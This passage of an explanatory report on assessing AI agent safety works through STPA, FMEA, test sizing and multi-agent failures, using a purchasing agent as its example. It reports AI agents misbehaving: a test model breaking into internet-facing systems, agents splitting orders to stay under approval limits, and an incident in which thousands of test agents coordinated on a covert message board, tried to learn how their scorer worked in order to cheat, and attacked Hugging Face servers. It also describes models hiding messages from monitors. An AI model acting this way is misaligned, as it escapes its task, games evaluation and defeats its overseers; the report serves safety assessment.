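The boundary assumption failed because the test network was connected to the internet. On an isolated network, the same model with the same prompt could have attacked only simulated companies. The attacks also took little skill, since Claude got in through weak passwords and services that required no login. However, the six runs are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would break into anything, because the exercises called for hacking and, as Anthropic notes, the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in released versions. AISI's own testing of Mythos 5 produced a separate reported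 incident that Anthropic also plans to examine.

The pump company can easily check its test environment. Before each series of tests, an engineer should try to reach an outside website and a real bank account from the test machine, and both attempts should fail. The engineer should also compare the test copy of the payment service with the real one. If the copy enforces the €5,000 limit and the real service doesn't, the agent will pass the test even if it would exceed the limit in its actual job.

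### Finding hazards with STPA

A list of parts does not show how they could cause harm together. The *STPA Handbook* teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem and looks for ways control could be inadequate even when every part works. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental firm in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as its designers intended, but when customers took the cars on a ferry, the ship's movement caused it to disable them, and the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

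The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this step to AI agents by listing the people involved, identifying what each values, and turning each value into a loss. The pump company wants to keep its money, the factory needs parts on time, and an honest supplier expects to be paid, so the losses are stolen or wasted money, a stopped production line and an unpaid supplier.

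The next step is to name the hazards, which are the system states that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the purchasing system commits more than €5,000 to a purchase without the clerk's approval. Inverting this hazard gives a constraint that the clerk must approve every purchase above €5,000 before any money leaves the company. If that constraint fails, a second one requires the company to detect the payment in time to recall it.

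The assessor then draws the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. At the pump company, the finance manager sets the limit, the clerk approves or refuses requests, and the agent sends instructions to the payment service. Payment confirmations and approval requests travel in the other direction. A line in the diagram means only that an instruction can be sent, and the assessor must not assume that anyone obeys it.

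For each instruction, the assessor considers four ways it could be unsafe. The handbook claims that there are no others. The table applies these four to the agent's instruction to pay.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give the instruction | It leaves an approved invoice unpaid, and the supplier holds back a part that the factory needs |
| The agent gives the instruction | It pays for a purchase above €5,000 that the clerk has not approved |
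| The timing or order is wrong | It pays an approved invoice after the supplier has cancelled the order |
| The instruction stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps a monthly payment running after a maintenance contract has ended |

The example here is the unsafe action in the second row. A full statement of it includes the controller (the purchasing agent), the type (the agent gives the instruction), the instruction (to pay), the context (the purchase exceeds €5,000 and the clerk has not approved it) and the hazard it leads to. The context has to describe the actual situation. Writing "The agent pays because it mistakenly treats the purchase as approved" would be a mistake, because it puts one possible cause into the definition and could lead the assessor to overlook the others.

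The last step is to look for causes. Some explain why the agent would give the instruction, and others explain how a proper instruction could go wrong afterwards:

- A supplier's email claims that the finance department has already approved the purchase, and the agent accepts the claim.
- The clerk approves a €6,000 order. The harness later condenses the agent's memory of this to "finance approves this supplier", and the agent pays the same supplier €20,000 for something else.
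- The agent splits a €20,000 purchase into five orders of €4,000, each within its limit.
- The clerk approves a payment of €8,000, and the agent sends the instruction once. The connection drops, the payment service repeats the instruction, and the company pays twice.

Each cause has a possible repair. The payment service could require a code for every large payment. The clerk's approval would generate the code, which would work only once, for one order, one amount and one bank account. That would deal with the false claim, the condensed memory and the double payment, but it would not stop the agent from splitting a purchase into orders too small to need a code. To catch those, the company would have to add up all orders to a supplier over a week or a month, which would send more small orders to the clerk. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation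 get used to them, so this repair could make the clerk less careful with large orders.

### Putting the limits outside the agent

Doshi and colleagues want separate software to check every tool call before it runs, so that the agent cannot bypass the company's rule. They advise against writing the rule into the agent's prompt and relying on the model to follow it. The software would block some actions, require others, allow harmless ones without asking, and refer the rest to a person.

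One example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, with tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the leak comes from combining tools that each work properly.

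Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of such an agent and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were in force, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This is strong evidence about the formal model but weaker evidence about a working agent, since they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for private data and for what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task, which suits the pump company better than a company with a general office assistant.

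Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a larger system, the whole organisation of a generic AI developer that runs an AI coding agent. One unsafe action they found was the safety team ordering the agent to stop only after it had done damage. The team might have noticed the problem in time but had to wait for a decision, or the warning might have sat in a queue. The same thing would happen at the pump company if an alert arrived on Friday evening and the clerk didn't read it until Monday. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they identified possible hazards without confirming that any developer has them.

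### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, works in the opposite direction. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes it as a bottom-up analysis, in which the assessor evaluates each component's failures and predicts their effects. For the purchasing agent, these failures might include an outage at the payment service, a delayed email, a wrong digit in an account number and a clerk who is off sick.

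This is useful for ordinary breakdowns. An assessor using FMEA would probably find the double payment, because it begins with a dropped connection, and might find it sooner than with STPA. The split purchase is harder to find with FMEA, because the agent, the limit and the payment service all work as specified. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. Slides published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, distinguish reliability from safety and note that a system can have either one without the other.

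Khlaaf also objects to using FMEA for AI because the method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, which means they have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design. For example, a spending limit that applies to each order separately will always allow a large purchase split into smaller ones. Language models complicate the distinction, since the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs. Testers can therefore measure how often an agent fails, but the figure depends heavily on which cases they test. Carlucci and colleagues also considered FMEA for their coding agent but decided against it because it is less suited to risks that arise from interactions between components.

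STPA's advantage is less certain on cost. The handbook reports that in all known comparisons, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, with much less time and money. But Leveson, one of the handbook's two authors, developed STPA, and it refers readers to STPA workshops for details. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls such methods labour-intensive and treats cost as the main limit on their use.

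Language models can do some of the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of unsafe actions. Carlucci and colleagues used one to propose causes, but caution that this can skew which causes people consider. For a system as small as the purchasing agent, a sensible compromise is to use STPA for the payment and approval steps and a short FMEA for outages.

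### How much testing is enough?

The hazard analysis supplies the cases to test. It can't show how often the agent fails, and testing every way of setting up the system would be impractical even for a small agent. Suppose, as an illustration, that a harness has five optional tools, three permission levels, a memory that can be on or off, and a human approval step that can be on or off. The number of configurations is

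2⁵ × 3 × 2 × 2 = 384

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the agent makes an unapproved payment in fewer than 1% of runs. As described earlier, the upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is 3/n, so one configuration needs about 300 runs without an unapproved payment. Testing all 384 configurations would take 115,200 runs, or 400 days at five minutes per run, one after another.

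Even then, the company could not say that every configuration had a failure rate below 1%. If all 384 had a true rate of exactly 1%, about 19 of them would still, by luck, get through 300 runs without a failure. To be 95% confident about all of them together, the company would need about 890 runs of each, or some 342,000 in total. A 1% limit is also lenient, since it would allow 30 unapproved payments a year at a company with 3,000 annual orders.

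In practice, the company can test the one configuration in use and lock the others. Permanently removing an optional tool halves the number of possible configurations. Limits outside the agent also help, because a fixed rule in the payment service needs far fewer tests than a model's judgement. A few payments just below, at and just above €5,000 will show whether the rule works, provided that the software always treats the same amount the same way.

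The calculation also requires independent runs. Suppose the company creates ten test invoices and runs each one 30 times. If the agent always mishandles one type of invoice, which accounts for 5% of real invoices, ten randomly chosen examples will not include that type with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The company would then see 300 runs without a failure, although the true failure rate is 5%. With 300 separately chosen invoices, the chance of missing that type would be about one in five million.

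The runs must also resemble the agent's real work, but even a random sample of real runs can miss rare failures. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of them. Four of the six involved the same coincidence of names, so an exercise using that name might have revealed the problem within a few attempts.

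Forged invoices need separate tests for the same reason. Last year's invoices contain few forgeries, and a fraudster will keep changing the wording until something works, so the failure rate on ordinary orders does not predict how often a fraudster will succeed. The company can ask a tester to spend a week trying to get a false payment through, and then report what the tester tried and what succeeded.

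Tests should also include the clerk. The company could place 60 faulty requests among the real ones over several months and block the resulting payments at a later step. If the clerk catches 54, the company can replace its guess that the clerk reads everything with an estimated miss rate of one in ten. The clerk should know that such tests take place, though this may make the result somewhat too favourable.

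### Should the unit include the organisation and the people affected?

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research and legal organisation at Columbia University, argues for assessing more than the technical system, because technical parts, staff, working practices and institutions produce harm together, so repairing one part may not reduce the harm. For example, the US built a $14.5 billion flood control system after Hurricane Katrina, but this did not repair the weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

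At the pump company, a wider assessment would cover the pressure on staff. If the finance department takes three days to approve a request, a factory manager with a broken machine may tell the agent to split the order to avoid the delay. This resembles the "ordinary abuse" by drivers that, according to the essay, carmakers have to allow for even if the sales contract forbids it. The assessor would also talk to suppliers. A new fraud check might protect the company's money but leave a small supplier unpaid for two months, and no test of the payment service would count that as a failure.

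The objection to such assessments is that they are slow, hard to repeat and of little use elsewhere. Interviews and observation take longer than automated tests, and people may behave differently when watched. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts could draw different control structures from the same sources and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, whose purpose is to make judgements open to inspection. A regulator who wants to compare two companies will find that unsatisfying. Findings about one clerk's workload also do not transfer to a clerk at another company.

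Much of this objection is right, but it applies mainly to the search for hazards. Once the search has produced a constraint, such as a maximum total per supplier, another assessor can test it the same way and get a comparable result. Other companies can also reuse the procedure, though not the findings. The purchasing agent's assessment should always include the clerk, because the result depends heavily on whether the clerk reads the requests. Suppliers can contribute through a few conversations. A full study of the organisation would be hard to justify for an agent that buys seals, but worthwhile for one that could injure people or cut off their income.

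### Changes that make the result invalid

A new tool, a higher limit or a rewritten prompt requires new tests, just as a new model version does. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats changes to the model as actions to analyse. Its checklist covers changes that are missing, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short, so an assessor would also consider an update that the company should have installed but didn't.

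A new model can make the safeguards around it out of date. Carlucci and colleagues describe a monitoring system that engineers have tuned to the old model's usual behaviour, so it may fail to detect abnormal behaviour as soon as the model is upgraded. After an upgrade, the pump company should retest its alerts as well as its agent.

Gradual changes are easier to miss. Carlucci and colleagues describe exceptions to the rules accumulating, staff deleting alerts that have never caught anything, and requests increasing while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision may be reasonable and still weaken control. They suggest tracking figures such as the number and age of exceptions, the time from an alert to a response, and each reviewer's workload. The pump company could decide in advance to do a new assessment if, for example, there are more than 40 approval requests a day or more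 than five standing exceptions.

### Causes that stay outside the boundary

This unit of assessment excludes the company's other agents. The assessor can send the purchasing agent a false request for ten times too many seals and see what it does. That test won't show why the stock agent would make such a request, or whether the invoice agent would notice the error. Reid and colleagues point out that agents are hard to manage because an unpredictable model makes a chain of decisions, and that this gets harder when several agents interact and no single one makes the decisions.

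An assessment of one deployed system also leaves out flaws that many deployments share. If a thousand companies use the same model, one well-worded forgery might work on all of them, which is a common-cause failure. Each company could assess its own agent correctly and find a loss it can afford. None of them would see the total loss, or the strain on a bank that receives a thousand requests to recall payments on the same morning.

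Finally, other firms can change parts of the system that the company does not own. The model developer may replace the model with a new version, and the payment provider may change how it checks new bank details. Contracts can require notice of such changes, but a supplier may not realise that a small change matters to an agent. The company could also run the same 20 test orders every morning and compare the results with the original assessment. Twenty orders are far too few to measure a failure rate of 1%, but they could reveal that a supplier has changed something overnight.

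## Assessing a group of agents run by one organisation

Even if each of the pump company's agents passes its own assessment, the group may still be unsafe, as Reid and colleagues warned. Suppose the company has two purchasing agents, each with a limit of €5,000 a week, and can afford €8,000 a week in total. No email can make either agent exceed its own limit, so each is safe whatever it receives, but together they can spend €10,000 a week, which is €2,000 more than the company can afford.

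*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes the same point formally. It calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. It shows that safety is not compositional by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. The paper also treats a system of agents as one bigger agent, as long as the whole system is viewed at once. An assessor can therefore use the same inventory, hazard analysis and tests as for a single agent system, but the inventory has to include the messages between the agents and everything they share, and the tests have to run the agents together.

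### Do groups behave worse in practice?

A formal argument shows that safe agents can form an unsafe group, but not how often this happens. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with groups on 12 tasks. Some groups acted as a consultancy proposing solutions to business problems, and others as a software team building products. The groups achieved the business goals better than single agents did, but followed the ethical specifications less well.

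The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents working on a narrow part of the job dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole job, and agents that behaved well failed to correct the others. At the pump company, a coordinating agent might split "cut the cost of seals by 10%" into smaller tasks, and the negotiating agent might then drop the rule against misleading suppliers. Twelve tasks in two kinds of office work are a narrow basis for a general claim. A company might avoid part of the problem by repeating the rule in every sub-task, though it would have to test whether that works.

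*Worse Together* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and found that giving each user a separate agent can worsen the result for the group. The same could easily happen inside one company. If the warehouse and the finance department each have an agent and draw on the same budget, the agents may have competing goals even though they have the same owner. A lead agent can help, but *Worse Together* notes that there may not be one in a system that developed without a plan.

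### Six ways a group can fail

The Gradient Institute's guide by Reid and colleagues describes six failure modes for agents under common governance. Several of its examples involve purchasing.

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's mistake carries into the next agent's work. For example, a forecasting agent might misread "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The procurement agent then buys material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. An assessor can test for this by planting such an error in an isolated copy of the system and adding up the resulting costs. Reid and colleagues would also time how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to the chart. The pump company could run both tests by planting a request for ten times as many seals as it needs.

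Agents can also misunderstand each other. If the pump company's stock agent reports that seals are "covered", meaning that a supplier has quoted a price, the purchasing agent may think they have already been ordered and not buy any. An assessor can search the message logs for ambiguous words and unanswered questions. A separate language model can do most of the reading once people have checked a sample of its judgements. The logs won't show messages that agents should have sent but didn't, so the assessor may also have to stop the system and ask each agent how it understands the situation. Even then, an agent's explanation of its behaviour may not match what caused it.

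Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on the same or similar models fail on the same inputs. In the guide's example, five fraud-detection agents run on variants of one model. Fraudsters find wording that the model always misjudges, so all five agents approve the fraudulent payments, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

Conformity bias also produces false agreement, but through conversation. For example, the invoice agent questions a new bank account, the purchasing agent replies that the supplier is well known, and the invoice agent withdraws a correct objection. The assessor can put the same question to an agent twice, once alone and once with made-up wrong answers from other agents, and count how often it abandons a correct answer. The assessor can also vary the number of agents that disagree to see how large a majority it takes to change the agent's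 answer.

Agents can also fail through deficient theory of mind, which means that an agent does not take into account what other agents know or will do. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. The inventory agent orders enough to meet that demand, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises them by 250%. Customers stop buying as the consoles arrive. An assessor can test for this failure by having each agent predict what the others will do next and comparing the predictions with what happens.

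Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents pursue conflicting goals. One of the retailer's agents has to keep products in stock, and another has to limit the cash tied up in stock. The second agent delays orders, so the first marks every order "critical". The second then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The hazard analysis of the single system found that the pump company's purchasing agent could split orders too. But an agent that never splits orders when it runs alone might start after weeks of having its orders blocked. Finding this takes a simulation of several months. The simulation needs to record total profit as well as stock and cash, because both agents can meet their own targets while the company loses money.

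### Three checks with a shared flaw

Companies often add a second or third check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose three agents check every invoice the pump company receives, and any one of them can stop the payment. Each agent misses 10% of false invoices. If they fail independently, a false invoice gets past all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that a fifth of each agent's misses come from a flaw that all three share, such as a way of announcing new bank details that the model always accepts. This is a common-cause failure. The shared flaw accounts for 2 percentage points of each agent's 10% miss rate, and failures of its own account for the other 8. The probability that all three miss the invoice is then

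0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%

If the company received 50 false invoices a year, it would pay about one every 20 years in the independent case and about one a year with the shared flaw, which is about twenty times as many.

For *n* agents that each miss a fraction *q* of false invoices, where a fraction *β* of the misses is shared, the formula is

P(all miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

The approximation ignores cases in which both kinds of failure happen at once, which hardly matters here. Adding agents reduces only the second term.

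| Checking agents | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

In the right-hand column, a fourth agent would catch almost no additional false invoices. Even if the agents shared only one in a hundred of their misses, three agents would let through about 0.2% of false invoices, twice the rate they would if their misses were independent.

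If an assessor tests each agent separately on 500 false invoices, each will miss about 50 whether or not the agents share a flaw. To detect a shared flaw, the assessor has to give all three agents the same 500 invoices and count those that all three miss. The expected number is 0.5 if the agents are independent and about 10 if a fifth of the misses are shared, so a test of this size would usually distinguish the two cases.

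Extra checks also give the clerk more work. If each agent wrongly stops 5% of genuine invoices, three agents whose errors are independent will together stop about 14%, and the clerk will have to review every invoice they stop.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share any gaps in what the model learned. They don't always fail together, because a model's output varies between runs and the agents may have different instructions. Still, there is little reason to expect their failures to be independent.

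Using different models has limited benefit. Reid and colleagues point out that models from different developers may have learned from the same web pages and gone through similar training. They also warn that a cautious organisation can make the problem worse by standardising on one model, which is easier to test and maintain but gives every agent the same flaws.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though their makers had announced no connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Accuracy and shared characteristics explained between 34% and 62% of the variation between pairs, so a buyer can't reliably use models' descriptions to pick two whose errors are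 independent.

These percentages show how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. They are not values of *β*, because the pump company needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same invoice. Some agreement also happens by chance, since two models that chose wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that even this baseline is too simple because models favour certain positions in a list. The paper compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and they were mostly confident in their shared errors. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and some of the questions may themselves be faulty.

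*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, comes closer to what the company needs. It found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on the other 1.6%. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong together on only about 0.003% of questions. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some questions are hard for every model, but some forgeries are too, so for the company this difficulty is also a common cause of failure.

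The pump company can measure overlap with a statistic from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). To calculate it, the company runs two models several times on each question and pairs every run of one with every run of the other. It then divides the number of pairs in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. An invoice check can miss a forgery in only one way, so two agents that both miss it give the same wrong answer. For two of the company's checking agents, the result would be about 5% if they failed independently and about 15% if they shared a fifth of their misses. None of these studies tested invoice checks, so the company will have to measure its own value.

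### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each of which exposes the organisation to more possible harm than the one before.

1. In simulations, the pump company's real agents deal with a simplified, artificial business. The assessor can repeat a month of orders many times, remove a message or replace one agent with a faulty one.
2. In sandboxed testing, the agents use realistic copies of the company's systems but cannot reach a supplier or a bank.
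3. In a pilot, they handle a small number of real orders under closer supervision than they will have later.
4. In full deployment, the company monitors for the failures it knows about and gives staff a way to report new ones.

If results from a later stage contradict those from an earlier one, the company should find out why before continuing. If any agent's prompt, tools or memory change during the process, the company must retest the whole group, not only that agent. A successful pilot may be misleading, because the extra supervision can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less.

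Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. If the simulated group gets one order in 200 wrong and the assessor chooses a factor of four, the company should plan for one in 50. The assessor has to use judgement in choosing the factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less like the real business.

The number of agents also matters. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulated groups of financial agents in which some members were harmful, and recorded when the whole group failed. It took more harmful agents to make a larger group fail, but they made up a smaller share of the group. For example, if 10 harmful agents can make a group of 100 fail, and the number needed grows with the square root of the group's size, then 20 can make a group of 400 fail, and the share falls from 10% to 5%. A company that tests a small copy of its system and finds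 that it tolerates 10% harmful agents could therefore be wrong to assume the same of the full-sized system.

The guide leaves out how serious a failure would be, because that depends on the organisation. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it helps an assessor find scenarios and estimate their probabilities but doesn't supply the consequences. It does suggest questions about them, including how far and how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. For example, the company can return surplus seals, perhaps for a fee, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

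The guide also contains little about deception. In July 2025 it described most risks to organisations as coming from agents that were not capable enough. A year later, a large group of agents caused serious harm because they were very capable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the rest. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They used an improvised message board in an internal service that supplied software packages. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal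 research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of these agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They expected the automated scorer to check whether they had cheated, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. OpenAI's report gives more weight to another motive, the search for solutions to the tasks.

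The agents divided up the work. While it was active, one agent issued about 10% of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would inform the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

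METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they expect it made errors they did not catch. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from METR's report. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of why the agents acted as they did.

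### What each assessment could have foreseen

Nobody carried out the three assessments beforehand, so what they would have found is a matter of inference from the two reports.

An assessment of the model could have found some of the tendencies behind the attack. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the model had probed systems outside its tasks increasingly often as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents had not become much more frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the model carried over the habit of communicating with other agents from training with an official collaboration tool. In a propensity test, assessors could have left a note from a fictional agent in the test environment and counted the runs in which the model answered it. This would have shown that the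 model was willing to cooperate, but probably not that hundreds of agents would organise themselves.

An assessment of one agent system would have covered the model working in its sandbox on an impossible task, with access to the package service and the usual product safeguards switched off. It might well have revealed the risk of escape. On 8 May, two months before the attack, a single agent with an impossible task had tried to reach the internet through that service and failed. The assessment could also have shown how much the missing safeguards mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its product harness and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

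Assessing a single agent would have missed what the agents gained from one another. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An agent that wrecks its own task to learn something gains nothing unless others can use the result. METR is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, since the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer and some of their work may have been a distraction.

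An assessment of the group would have started with what the agents shared, mainly the model and a service where all of them could leave data. Many also shared a reason to cheat. The assessor would then have run many agents together and searched the service for messages. Ten agents running for an hour might have produced none. Reid and colleagues' guide could have led the assessor to skip this test, because the guide assumes that designers meant their agents to interact. It is safer to treat agents as a group whenever they share something that one of them can change.

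OpenAI already had evidence of this kind. On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the package service asking for a missing file, and other agents began to find such notes the next day. An internal team noticed message-board activity later that month. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI reported that the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised the board or its significance. A group assessment might have given someone the job of connecting these signs, but that person would also have needed the authority to stop the tests.

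### Would better isolation have been enough?

The problem was arguably a failure to isolate the agents, not the choice of what to assess. If the agents had been unable to reach one another, there would have been no group, and assessing one agent would have covered all of them. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This partly supports the argument, because the agents could not have attacked jointly without the messages. Much of the company's response, like the changes to its safety rules described earlier, concerns isolation and monitoring.

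However, an assessor can't confirm isolation by testing one agent, because a lone agent that looks for messages will find none. The test needs at least two agents, one that tries to leave a message and another that tries to find it. Closing one channel may not be enough either. At OpenAI, agents found a new way to use the package service for messages on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and METR found signs of smaller channels elsewhere.

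Isolated agents can still add up to a large risk. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing something harmful and OpenAI runs 20,000 of them, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Reporting only the rate for one agent would make the risk look negligible. When agents share a model, several of them are also likely to find the same weakness. On 9 July two research agents independently gained the same unauthorised access to the machine that hosted their sandbox.

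The argument is mostly right for separate test runs. If someone had checked the isolation with several agents at once and scaled the failure rate to the number of runs, that would probably have prevented the joint attack and made single-agent assessment nearly sufficient. Isolation doesn't work for the pump company, because its agents have to exchange messages to do their jobs.

The company can still isolate the invoice agent's work by giving it the order, the delivery note and the invoice, but not the purchasing agent's opinion of the supplier. The invoice agent then couldn't simply repeat that opinion. If both agents run on the same model, the same forged email might still fool both, so the company should test both agents with the same forgeries.

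## Assessing an ecosystem of agents run by different organisations

The pump company controls its own three agents, but not its suppliers' agents or those of other companies that buy seals. When it assesses its own system, it can assume that outside agents will behave as badly as possible, but an assessor who wants to know how the whole market for seals might behave has to include those agents in the assessment.

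The agents' owners have different goals, since a supplier wants a high price and a buyer wants a low one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning agents with their owners does not prevent conflict between owners whose interests diverge. The agents' configurations are private. No supplier will reveal the lowest price its agent may accept, and many won't say which model it runs on. The ecosystem also keeps changing, as new buyers join and suppliers replace their models without telling anyone.

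The assessor therefore can't list every part, fix one configuration and test it, as the pump company did with its own agent. A result for today's mix of agents may not hold for next month's. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models played a repeated game where cooperation benefits the group, and later generations inherited successful strategies. The Claude group cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. The GPT-4 group began at around 70% and declined, and the Gemini group was often below 60%. These models are now old, and each group contained only one kind, so the figures can't be used to predict how a real market would behave. But they suggest that a market could change noticeably if a popular supplier of agents switched models.

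### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What people want | Example in the market for seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | Cooperation | The purchasing agent and a haulier's agent both want a delivery to arrive, but one reads 4/7 as 4 July and the other as 7 April |
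| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Cooperation | Every buyer's agent reserves seals from five suppliers and later cancels four, so no supplier knows the real demand |
| Collusion | Usually competing, with a gain to share | Competition | Suppliers' agents learn that when one raises its price, the others will follow |

The report's own experiment on miscoordination used two models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules. American rules have drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and Indian rules to the left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Testing either specialised model against its own country's rules would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

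The evidence on conflict includes GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource such as the fish in a lake. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

The best evidence from a real market concerns collusion. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted programs that adjusted prices automatically. In areas with two competing stations, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the programs had learned to collude without being told to. An assessor who examined only one station's program would have found that it did its job well. These programs were much simpler than today's agents, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on AI collusion is speculative or limited to simple settings.

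Reading the agents' messages may not be enough to detect collusion. The petrol stations' programs needed only to see each other's prices. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. In one experiment, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5.

Better models should reduce miscoordination because they communicate better. Hammond and colleagues do not expect them to reduce conflict or collusion, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes because they pursue their owners' interests more effectively.

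The report also names seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent knows something that others don't and has a reason to hide it | A supplier's agent falsely claims that seals are running out |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole | A new marketplace connects buyers who used to be separate, and a rumour reaches all of them |
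| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful behaviour | Companies keep the agents that bluff best, so bluffing becomes normal |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Orders raise the price, and the rising price triggers more orders |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | A supplier can't prove that it will hold its price, so buyers order early |
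| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has | Agents that each know part of a production process can together run all of it |
| Multi-agent security | Connections give attackers new routes | A forged notice passes from one supplier's agent to its customers' agents |

An assessor can ask how each of the seven factors might produce each of the three failures, which gives 21 questions. Some will lead to the same scenario because the factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete.

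### Working through a scenario

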